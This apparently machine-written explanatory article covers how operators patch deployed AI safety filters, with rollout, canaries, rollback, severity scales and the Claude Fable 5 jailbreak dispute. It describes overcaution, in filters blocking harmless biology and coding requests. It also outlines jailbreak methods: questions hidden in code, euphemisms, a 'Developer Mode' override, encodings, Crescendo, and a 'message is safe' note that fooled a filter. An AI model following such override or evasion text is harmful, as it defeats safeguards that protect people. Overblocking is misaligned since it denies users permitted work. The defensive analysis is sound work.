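# Patching AI models and safety filters in live service: staged rollout, retesting, rollback and the risk of regressions

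## What a safety patch changes, and why speed and caution conflict

A safety patch is a change that an operator (the company that runs the service) makes to a deployed AI system to stop a specific kind of harmful output or action. When someone finds a way to get harmful material out of the system, the operator has to block that method while everyone else keeps using the service for ordinary work.

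*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an announcement from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a safety patch. Researchers at Amazon had used a prompting technique to get past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them. Anthropic, which had meanwhile suspended the model because of a US export-control order, trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which affects programmers who had nothing to do with the attack.

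The Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A single prompt that works matters less to an operator than an attack route, which is a reproducible way past a safeguard together with its variants, such as the same request in another language. A hot patch is a safety patch that the operator applies outside the normal release cycle while the service keeps running. For example, an operator might add a rule at noon to block a prompt that began to circulate that morning. Fable 5 was offline when Anthropic built its new classifier, so that patch was not a hot patch.

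### One request and the parts it passes through

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a jailbreak in which a user pastes in code and asks for an analysis. Several functions in the code each return a word or two, and in the right order the words form a question about making dangerous substances. The user tells the model to assemble the question and answer it with brackets between the letters.

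The service first places its system prompt, a set of standing instructions written by the operator, in front of the request. The operator can change this prompt in a few minutes and might add a line telling the model never to answer questions hidden in code. But the model may not follow that line, and the service adds it to every conversation, including those of people with honest reasons to join strings together.

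The input filter comes next. A filter is any component other than the main model that inspects requests, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text) and can block or redirect them. Some filters are written rules, and others are trained classifiers, smaller models that give each text a score. The operator chooses the threshold score that triggers a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists memory, connected applications, web results and files among the things the company's checks review, so text that the user never typed can trigger them.

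An operator can change a filter in several ways, some much faster than others. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that the network company Cisco runs to protect its customers' AI applications. Its analysts answer a new attack with a text-matching rule first, because they can release one rapidly and predict fairly well what it will block. An update to a trained detection model goes through stages that take several days to weeks. The guardrail in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses a readable list of permitted and forbidden intents, which its operators prefer to edit rather than retrain the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic combined the two approaches. It rewrote the rules that define what the biology filter should block, used them to produce new training data and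 retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the filter then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests.

The main model then processes the request. Retraining it is the largest change an operator can make, and can alter its behaviour on any subject. The operator can instead send traffic to a different version of the model, lower the temperature, which sets how random the choice of each word is, or adjust a filter that works on the model's activations. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, one such filter, a linear probe that needs very little compute, monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then blocks or allows the exchange based on a weighted sum of the two scores. The threshold and the weights are ordinary settings that the operator can adjust without changing the model.

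If the model calls a tool, for instance to run code or send an email, the operator can withdraw the tool, narrow its permissions, or require a person's approval before it runs. These measures are blunt but quick, and they stop an action even where the model's text is not blocked.

The output filter inspects the answer as the model produces it, but inspecting the answer alone was not enough. Attackers got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked innocent without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested a classifier that scores the answer together with the request. This also helps when a question is hidden in scattered code, because the question becomes easier to detect once the model starts to assemble it. Serious breaches fell from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attempts by paid testers.

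When a filter blocks the main model, some services send the request to a less capable fallback model. Anthropic sends flagged cybersecurity requests from Claude Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8 and dual-use biology requests from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, while attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning get no answer. Operators can change this routing by topic without changing either model. Businesses that use Claude through its programming interface have to set up their own fallbacks, and until they do, a block ends the response. A patch that is a small nuisance in the chat application can therefore break a business customer's product.

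### How a filter goes wrong

A false positive is a harmless request that a filter blocks, such as a nurse's question about a toxic dose. A miss is a harmful request that a filter lets through. The scattered code would be a miss if the input filter passed it. Recall is the share of harmful requests that a filter catches, so a filter that catches 90 out of 100 harmful requests has a recall of 90%.

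Recall is hard to measure on live traffic because nobody has a full list of the harmful requests. Anthropic also runs a monitor that flags conversations after the model has answered but doesn't block them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the monitor finds 78% of the conversations that a heavier classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure recall only against the heavier classifier's verdicts, and that classifier also misses some harmful conversations.

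Lowering a given classifier's threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, and operators sometimes do this on purpose. Anthropic uses "safety margin" for requests that are probably harmless but that it blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including ones about ordinary lab results.

### The case for going slowly, and its price

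A regression is behaviour that was right before a patch and is wrong after it. For example, a filter might start blocking a student's debugging question that it allowed before the patch. Software companies have long had a routine for finding regressions before they reach all users, and AI operators have adopted it.

The routine can begin in shadow mode, in which the operator runs the new version on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues did this with their filter system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The next step is the canary, a small share of live traffic that gets the new version first and is compared with a control group on the old one. *Canary Release* (2014) traces the name to the caged canaries that miners carried underground because toxic gas would kill the birds before the miners. It cites Jez Humble and Dave Farley's book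 *Continuous Delivery* for a description of the technique, also called phased or incremental rollout. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives, so a 5% canary limits the failures to 1% of all requests.

If the canary goes badly, the operator rolls back by returning traffic to the previous version. In Google's example, that means sending the 5% back to the old release. Cloud providers now sell this whole sequence as a service for machine-learning models. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes one that moves a portion of traffic, watches a set of alarms for a fixed period and rolls back automatically if one goes off.

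All of this takes time, and during every hour of observation, the hole that a safety patch is meant to close stays open and is known to at least one person outside the company. Delaying a new feature doesn't carry this risk. Swanda and colleagues want protections out before an attack becomes readily available to anyone. They also warn that a new model may block inputs its predecessor passed and disrupt customers' work, so a safe release needs a gradual rollout and enough observations to be statistically meaningful. They acknowledge that speed and caution can conflict.

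Skipping the observation period has often gone badly. Google has found that changes to programs or configuration trigger most of its incidents. Releasing a change everywhere at once also exposes every user to its defects, as happened in the internet company Cloudflare's outages in late 2025.

### Why AI systems make it harder

Unlike most ordinary programs, language models often respond differently to the same input, and may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts drew more than one kind of response (refusal, partial answer or full answer). At temperature zero, which should remove randomness, 5% to 12% still did, although some of that variation came from the model that judged the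 answers. Larger commercial models may be more consistent than these small ones. Still, when an operator retests a patched system with the reported attack and its variants, a single refusal is weak evidence that the patch has blocked the attack.

Trained classifiers have a different problem, which is that an update can raise overall accuracy and still introduce new errors. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, ask how many individual verdicts change when an update raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. In the best case, the new model corrects a tenth of the old errors and changes nothing else, so 1% of verdicts change. In the worst case, it corrects all the old errors, which were 10% of inputs, but misclassifies another 9% that the old model got right, so 19% of verdicts change. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the harmful changes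 negative flips, meaning cases that the old model classified correctly and the new one does not. The worst case above has a negative flip rate of 9%.

Actual filter updates look milder than that. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports on 79 safety classifier updates that had passed an acceptance check. Recall rose in 44 of them and fell in 8. The share of harmless requests blocked rose in 25 and fell in 12, and the largest rise was 0.89 percentage points.

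A filter's behavior can also change when nobody has edited the filter. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines filters that use the main model's activations. The operator sets the threshold so that the filter blocks 1% of harmless prompts. A later update to the model changes the activations and therefore the filter's scores, so the actual rate may end up far from 1%. The paper defines failure as the rate at least doubling or falling to half or less.

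### An imagined service

The remaining difficulty is that harmful requests are rare. In an invented example that later sections reuse, a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and 9,999,900 harmless ones. The service's filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless requests a day.

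| Invented figures, per day | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 |

Of roughly 10,090 blocks, only 90 are correct, or one in 112, even though nothing is wrong with the filter. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) describes the general error, the base-rate fallacy: even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare enough. That benchmark assumes that 8% of cases are malicious. At that rate, 98.7% of the invented filter's blocks would be correct, so a test set with many attacks makes the filter's blocks look far more reliable than they will be in service.

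The invented rate of 0.1% is in a realistic range. In their month of shadow mode Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05%, against 0.38% for an earlier system. On the imagined service that would come to 5,000 and 38,000 flagged requests a day. (A flag rate includes the harmful requests too, but at one in 100,000 they hardly change it.)

Suppose someone posts a working jailbreak and 200 people a day copy it. Harmful requests rise to 300 a day, but the filter still stops only the same 90, so its recall drops from 90% to 30%. Another 210 get through each day until the filter is patched. If the operator instead rushes out a retrained filter whose false positive rate is 0.89 percentage points higher, the largest rise among the 79 updates above, it blocks an extra 89,000 harmless requests on its first day.

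A canary would catch the second mistake quickly. At 1% of traffic it receives 100,000 requests a day, of which the old filter would wrongly block about 100 and the bad version nearly 1,000. Lost recall would be much harder to detect, because the same canary normally receives only about one harmful request a day. If a patch lowered recall from 90% to 80%, the canary would let through about six harmful requests in a month instead of the old filter's three, and the operator would know the count only if somebody had recognised all six.

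## Judging a reported jailbreak and limiting harm first

Harmful requests are so rare in ordinary traffic that an operator often learns of a jailbreak only because somebody reports it. The report may be a full transcript with the prompt, or just a phone call. The operator then reproduces the jailbreak, compares the output with what weaker or public models already produce, scores the severity, temporarily contains the harm and sets a deadline for the permanent fix. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, the operator contains the harm first.

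### Reproducing the attack

The operator runs the prompt on the model version the reporter used, with the same system prompt, tools and account type. It also records each filter's score, because engineers need to know whether the input filter missed the request or the output filter missed the answer.

One failed attempt is weak evidence that a reported jailbreak is false. Larsen got different kinds of response from the same prompt, and Kumari, in *Explained*, relays a warning from Microsoft that a prompt that fails once may work when someone changes or repeats it. If a jailbreak works one time in five, ten attempts will all fail in about 11% of cases, and twenty attempts in about 1%. Before closing a report as false, an operator should probably try the prompt at least twenty times, along with some variants.

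The length of the conversation matters too. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, developed a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours. Within days the institute had extended it to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. An operator that tested only the single exchange would underrate such a jailbreak.

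CNAS also recommends testing each attack on models from other companies. It wants the US National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, to run these tests as a standing process. An operator can run a smaller version itself to learn which companies to warn. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, the industry body's members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks.

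### Comparing the output with what attackers already have

How much harm a jailbreak can do depends largely on what the attacker could get without it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbroken model that found it would have given an attacker something new. Finding it with a model today wouldn't help an attacker, because every scanner detects it.

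For a fair comparison, the weaker models should get the same code and the same number of attempts, with no hint about where the flaw is, since a model told which function to look at may find a bug it would never have found alone. The operator should also test the jailbroken model on harder code than the reporter did, because a report contains only what the reporter tried. Weaker models may match all of those examples and still fall short of what the jailbreak makes possible.

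The baseline also depends on other companies' safeguards. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI describes testing four leading models for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It ran 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques against each model. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

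An attacker who is refused by one model can move to another, so a jailbreak of a well-guarded model may add little to what people can already get from a poorly guarded one. That is a sound reason to give the jailbreak a low score, but it becomes more serious if other companies repair their safeguards, which the operator doesn't control.

### Scoring severity

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer rates a finding on four axes:

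- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 goes to output at the level of a domain expert, or output that significantly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if the output mixes good results with bad ones and an expert has to sort them.
- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
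- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack. The skill that counts here is skill with language models, whereas hacking expertise belongs under capability gain.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

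If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four axes and converts the sum into a provisional level, which the operator may raise but never lower. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is severe enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; there is no near-term fix; or the jailbreak could be combined with other open findings.

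In an invented example, a researcher reports that a model will look for a certain type of flaw in web applications if the user disguises the request as a translation exercise. The trick works on the first or second try, and someone has already posted it on a public forum. The operator gives the same code to three public models. If they find the same flaws, the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0, even though the trick is easy to use and publicly known.

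Suppose instead that on harder code the jailbroken model finds flaws that the public models miss, although half of its findings are wrong. Capability gain might then be 2 out of 4. Breadth is low but above zero, since the trick works on many applications but only one type of flaw. Ease of weaponization is fairly high because the prompt needs no skill, though the attacker still has to turn a flaw into an attack. Discoverability gets the full score. If the sum came out at medium, the operator could raise the rating to high because a fix would take months, but it could not lower the rating to low on the grounds that it expected few attackers to bother.

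The floor guards against an operator understating a flaw in its own product. But most of the judgement goes into scoring the axes, before the floor applies, and a zero for capability gain ends the assessment. An outsider checking a CJS rating should therefore start with how the operator ran the comparison with other models.

CNAS proposed its own four axes on June 26, 2026, as a guide for the US government. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework that November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

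| What the scorer judges | Anthropic's CJS draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| Range of tasks it works on | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis | Ease of deployment |
| How many people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
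| Single exchange, long conversation or agent task | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |

CNAS mainly adds a measure of depth, which distinguishes a jailbreak that yields one paragraph of text from one that holds while a model works for hours with tools. Anthropic's scale reflects this difference only indirectly, through capability gain and ease of weaponization. CNAS has no point at which scoring stops, and it treats capabilities that are already available as low severity. It also applies beyond cybersecurity, since its widest grade of universality covers jailbreaks that work across several domains.

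The Forum scores each axis from 0 to 3. The invented finding, in its more serious version, might get 2 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 2 for deployment and 3 for discovery. The first two scores give 3 out of 6 for severity, and the last two give 5 out of 6 for likelihood. The Forum adds these totals to reach a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling on the rest. A finding that scores zero there is left to the company's ordinary policies and to standard cybersecurity ratings, but the Forum stresses that a zero does not make a jailbreak harmless.

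Neither scale is settled. Anthropic still described CJS as an early draft on its page in late November 2026. The Forum was taking comments until December 21 and advised against relying on version 1.0 before then. Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped write that version.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article by a security practitioner, compares jailbreak scores with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS score, although the score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a different decision method. The article predicts a similar problem with jailbreak scores,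 because CJS would rate a technique the same whether it was used on a customer service chatbot or on a model that controls production systems, although these are very different events. It also questions whether outsiders will trust a scale owned by the companies it scores.

The point about deployment seems right, and operators can act on it without waiting for a better scale. Next to the score, they should record which tools and whose data the model can access in their service, and which actions it can take without a person's approval.

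### Containing the harm in the meantime

An interim measure has to work before anyone fully understands the attack. The speeds in this table are rough estimates for an operator that built the necessary controls beforehand.

| Measure | Speed | Cost to users | How easily the operator can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen a filter | Minutes for a threshold or a rule | More false positives on and around the topic | Easily, by restoring the old setting |
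| Send a topic to a fallback model | Minutes | Weaker answers on that topic, and none for business customers without a fallback | Easily |
| Disable a tool | Minutes | Every task that needs the tool stops | Easily, though interrupted jobs may need restarting |
| Restrict access | Minutes if the operator already verifies users, otherwise weeks | Excluded users lose the model or the feature | Slowly, if each user has to apply |
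| Suspend the model | Minutes | Everyone loses the model | Easily in technical terms, but others may have a say in its return |

In the previous section's imagined service, 210 harmful requests got through each day after a jailbreak was posted, and 200 of them were copies of it. Suspending the model would stop all 210 but also turn away about 10 million harmless requests, or nearly 48,000 for each harmful one. If the jailbreak's topic makes up 2% of traffic, sending those requests to a fallback model would give 200,000 of them a weaker answer, about 1,000 for each copy. If a wider filter wrongly blocked another 89,000 requests, that would be about 450 for each copy.

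The filter is the better choice on these invented figures, but they are based on it catching every copy. A rule written in an hour may block the posted wording and miss the first variant. Suspension stops the variants too, so it makes sense when a single success could be catastrophic, but hardly ever otherwise. Disabling a tool works better when the danger comes from the model's actions and its text alone is fairly harmless.

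Restricting access can be the most precise of the five measures if the operator already knows who its users are. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a programme, which Anthropic expanded in October 2026, that relaxes blocks for approved security professionals in three tiers. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. In the tier for defensive work, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. In the tier for authorised attack testing, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. An operator with tiers like these can close a topic to the public while defenders keep working, but it can't build them during an emergency. Anthropic aims to answer applications for the defensive tier within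 a few days, and reviews for the attack-testing tier may take a few weeks.

CNAS lists the responses from least to most severe: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access. It also suggests a measure outside the model, helping the likely targets strengthen their defences. That may be the only option left once an attacker has copied the output.

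### Setting a deadline

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its announcement gives no time limits for less severe findings.

For comparison, Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) covers deadlines for ordinary software bugs that Anthropic finds in other people's software and reports to them. From January 2027 the company will publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days, down from 90, and all others after 45. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting keep a seven-day limit. Anthropic shortened the deadlines because other models are increasingly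 likely to find the same bugs.

The policy does not cover jailbreaks, but its reasoning also applies to them, since a second person may well find the same one. The operator of a hosted model also has an easier job than a software vendor, because it changes one service and does not have to wait for thousands of customers to install an update. Thirty days therefore looks generous for a serious jailbreak. Hours for containment and one to three weeks for a retrained filter would fit the recorded cases, including Swanda and colleagues' Cisco system, where a new detection model takes several days to weeks.

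The interim measure needs its own end date. Without one, a filter widened in a hurry can stay wide for months, because the users it wrongly blocks are scattered and nobody is responsible for narrowing it.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with a much larger safety margin than any earlier Claude model. Users complained about its restrictions from the start, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

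Within days, US officials learned of the Amazon researchers' report, and CNAS also mentions researchers at several other companies. Amazon's prompting technique had led the model to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to CNAS, the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

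On June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the administration described the severity very differently. CNAS quotes Anthropic as initially describing "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had seen only "verbal evidence". After two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic called the finding a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. It argued that the technique had reached into the safety margin but had exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos apart. The administration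 cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. It called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner", which does not establish how dangerous the output was.

Anthropic's main evidence is that many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws in its tests. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the finding would probably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. However, Anthropic published the scale only after the dispute. In its announcement, it did not report how many attempts the other models needed, what hints they had, or whether anyone tried the technique on harder code, where Fable 5 might have found things the others could not. The administration feared that wider possibility, and showing that other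 models can match the examples in the report does not rule it out.

Anthropic still patched the route. Working with the government, it trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though what that figure proves is a question for retesting. In the remaining cases, according to the company, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

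CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the patch, and its researchers, according to Anthropic, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That judgment also covers the old safeguards, which the Amazon researchers had bypassed, so it is little evidence of what the patch added. Resilient Cyber says CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, a claim that is not in Anthropic's announcement, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* applies the praise only to the new safeguards.

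Anthropic's announcement lacks several things a reader would need to judge the patch. Anthropic did not include the Amazon report or CAISI's results. It did not say how many attempts the 99% was based on or whether they included variants of the technique. It also gave no false positive rate for coding and debugging, before or after the patch, so outsiders cannot tell whether programmers lost one request in a thousand or one in twenty. The Resilient Cyber article describes how its author set off a classifier while using Fable 5 to look for recent literature on jailbreaks and ended up with Opus 4.8.

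The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the directive. Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved on June 26. FAR.AI's leaderboard, published four weeks later, showed no universal jailbreak in Fable 5. That result supports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are strong in general, but it doesn't test the Amazon technique, which nobody had called universal. A search like FAR.AI's can also miss jailbreaks. It found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol either, yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports one that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

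## Choosing what to change and building the patch

After containing the harm, the operator chooses a more lasting fix. The choice depends mostly on why the attack got through, and the best clue is the filter scores from reproducing the attack. A score just under the threshold means the filter almost caught the request. A score near zero suggests the filter's training never covered anything similar.

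*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers and traces its misses to two causes. Some missed requests are for a familiar kind of harm in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese. Others use ordinary language about a subject missing from the training data, such as help with gambling. A text-matching rule can work against a distinctive form, but it can hardly distinguish a request for gambling tips from a request for help to stop gambling.

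### Text-matching rules

A text-matching rule blocks any request or answer that contains a given pattern. Swanda and colleagues write theirs in YARA, a tool that malware analysts use to recognise malicious files. A YARA rule can combine words, byte sequences and regular expressions (patterns with wildcards) with operators such as "and" and "or".

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 jailbreak that would suit such a rule. It told ChatGPT to ignore its earlier instructions and act as if in a "Developer Mode", and it ended with a blank for the user's question. A rule that flags prompts containing both the order to ignore instructions and a mention of Developer Mode would catch every exact copy, whatever question filled the blank.

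At Cisco, software suggests distinctive patterns and an analyst writes the rule. An automatic scan then checks the rule against the company's stored prompts to find legitimate ones it would block. The rule fails once an attacker rewords the template. Encoding the prompt in Base64, which turns text into apparently random letters and digits, removes every word in the pattern. A rule against all Base64 text would catch that version, but it would also block programmers who paste encoded data for ordinary reasons.

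Deleting a rule completely reverses its effect. A rule's mistakes are also easy to explain, because each block comes from a pattern that a person can read. The Developer Mode rule, for example, would block a journalist who pastes the whole prompt to ask how the prompt works.

### Filter thresholds

Changing a threshold only requires setting a new number. The table shows seven invented requests, scored on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the operator lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60.

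| Invented request | Harmful? | Score | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Plain request for a nerve agent recipe | Yes | 0.97 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same request disguised as a screenplay | Yes | 0.71 | Miss | Blocked |
| The same request in Base64 | Yes | 0.12 | Miss | Miss |
| Nurse's question about a toxic dose | No | 0.66 | Allowed | False positive |
| Student's question about how pesticides work | No | 0.62 | Allowed | False positive |
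| Novelist's question about a poisoning scene | No | 0.45 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Request for a pasta recipe | No | 0.01 | Allowed | Allowed |

Lowering the threshold raises recall from one third to two thirds, but the filter now also blocks the nurse's and the student's requests. The Base64 request still gets through. To stop it, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.12, which would block everything in the table except the pasta recipe. A lower threshold helps against attacks that score just below the current one, but it is almost no use against attacks in a form the filter doesn't recognise.

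Piet and colleagues measured this trade-off on a detector trained on one month of jailbreaks from 2023. The detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks from the following months when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, and 95.8% when it was set to wrongly flag 0.1%. On the imagined service, with its 100 harmful requests among 10 million a day, raising the rate of wrong flags from 0.1% to 1% would stop about two more harmful requests a day and block another 90,000 harmless ones. That would be a bad trade on an ordinary day, but it could make sense for a few days if hundreds of copies of a new jailbreak were scoring just below the threshold.

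### Instructions to the model

An extra line in the system prompt acts on the model itself, so it can help where the filters have no relevant training, but vague instructions do little. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried the line "Generate safe responses" on small open models as a baseline for their method. It reduced toxic output only marginally, and a similar line about fairness hardly affected gender bias.

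Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested a more elaborate version. For each known attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a short suffix to attach to the user's prompt, reminding the model of its principles. It then revised the suffix up to five times, until the attack failed and a similar harmless prompt still got an answer. The system stored the suffixes and attached one to any new prompt that resembled a known attack. When the researchers had only the observed jailbreaks to work from, this method beat both text rules and a retrained filter. But it gained little from additional examples, and the other two soon overtook it.

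An instruction in the model's prompt is a sensible patch for the first day, when the operator has one transcript and no training data. The operator can undo it by deleting the line. Its side effects are harder to predict than a filter rule's, because an instruction about one kind of request may make the model more hesitant about similar ones.

### Retraining a filter from a few examples

When Peng and colleagues published in November 2024, most jailbreak researchers were trying to build a fixed defence that no attack could get past, and attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. The group, which included researchers at Anthropic, asked how much an operator could block after seeing only a few attacks. The models they used are long out of date, but later systems still use much the same method.

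Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, contains six published jailbreak strategies. Each has an original form and an altered form, which simulates an attacker adapting to the patch. Cipher, for example, encodes requests in ASCII codes or by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and its altered form uses Morse code. Crescendo leads the model towards a forbidden subject over several turns. Its altered form also encodes the user's messages in Base64 or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits.

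The defender received one or more successful attacks in their original form and none in the altered form. The training examples and the two tests each used a separate set of 100 harmful requests, so a defence could not succeed by memorising requests. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each with Meta's open classifier Llama Guard 2 filtering its inputs. To measure false positives, the researchers counted refusals on WildChat, a collection of real questions to ChatGPT.

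They retrained the filter as follows:

1. They took one successful jailbreak from each strategy.
2. They gave it to another model, Llama 3.1 70B, which summarised the trick and wrote similar prompts for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. They mixed the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless WildChat questions.
4. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the mixture for one pass, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone.
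5. They reset the threshold so that the system refused as many requests in the training data as before.

The last step makes the comparison fair, because a filter can appear to improve simply by blocking more of everything. After retraining on one example per strategy, the filter cut the success rate of original attacks by 99.6% and of altered attacks by 93.6%. The other four methods used the same examples and variants.

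| Method | What it builds | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | A retrained input filter | Best on original and altered attacks, with a minimal rise in refusals |
| Regex | Text-matching rules written and revised by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 15 times fewer successes on original attacks from one example, but much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding | A simple classifier that works on numerical summaries of prompts | Also much weaker on altered attacks |
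| Guard few-shot | A list of the five most similar known jailbreaks, placed in the filter's own prompt | Held up better on altered attacks than Regex or Embedding |
| Defense prompt | The stored suffixes described above | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on original ones |

Most of the retrained filter's advantage came from the generated variants. When the researchers filled the training set with only copies of the observed jailbreak, attacks of both forms together succeeded 12% of the time. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants for each strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest lowered the success rate by about 40%.

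Some of the variants were faulty. Llama was once supposed to write a disguised request for bomb instructions but produced a question about building an emergency warning device for a community. If such a prompt is labelled "harmful" in the training data, it may teach the filter to block harmless questions, so an operator has to check the generated variants.

The low refusal figures are probably too optimistic, because both the harmless training prompts and the refusal test came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may partly have adapted to that collection. They also warn that an attacker who knows the method could design attacks to get around it. A filter built from a language model can also be misled by instructions. The researchers got one strategy past Llama Guard 2 by adding a note to each message stating that the message was safe.

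### Filters that keep learning

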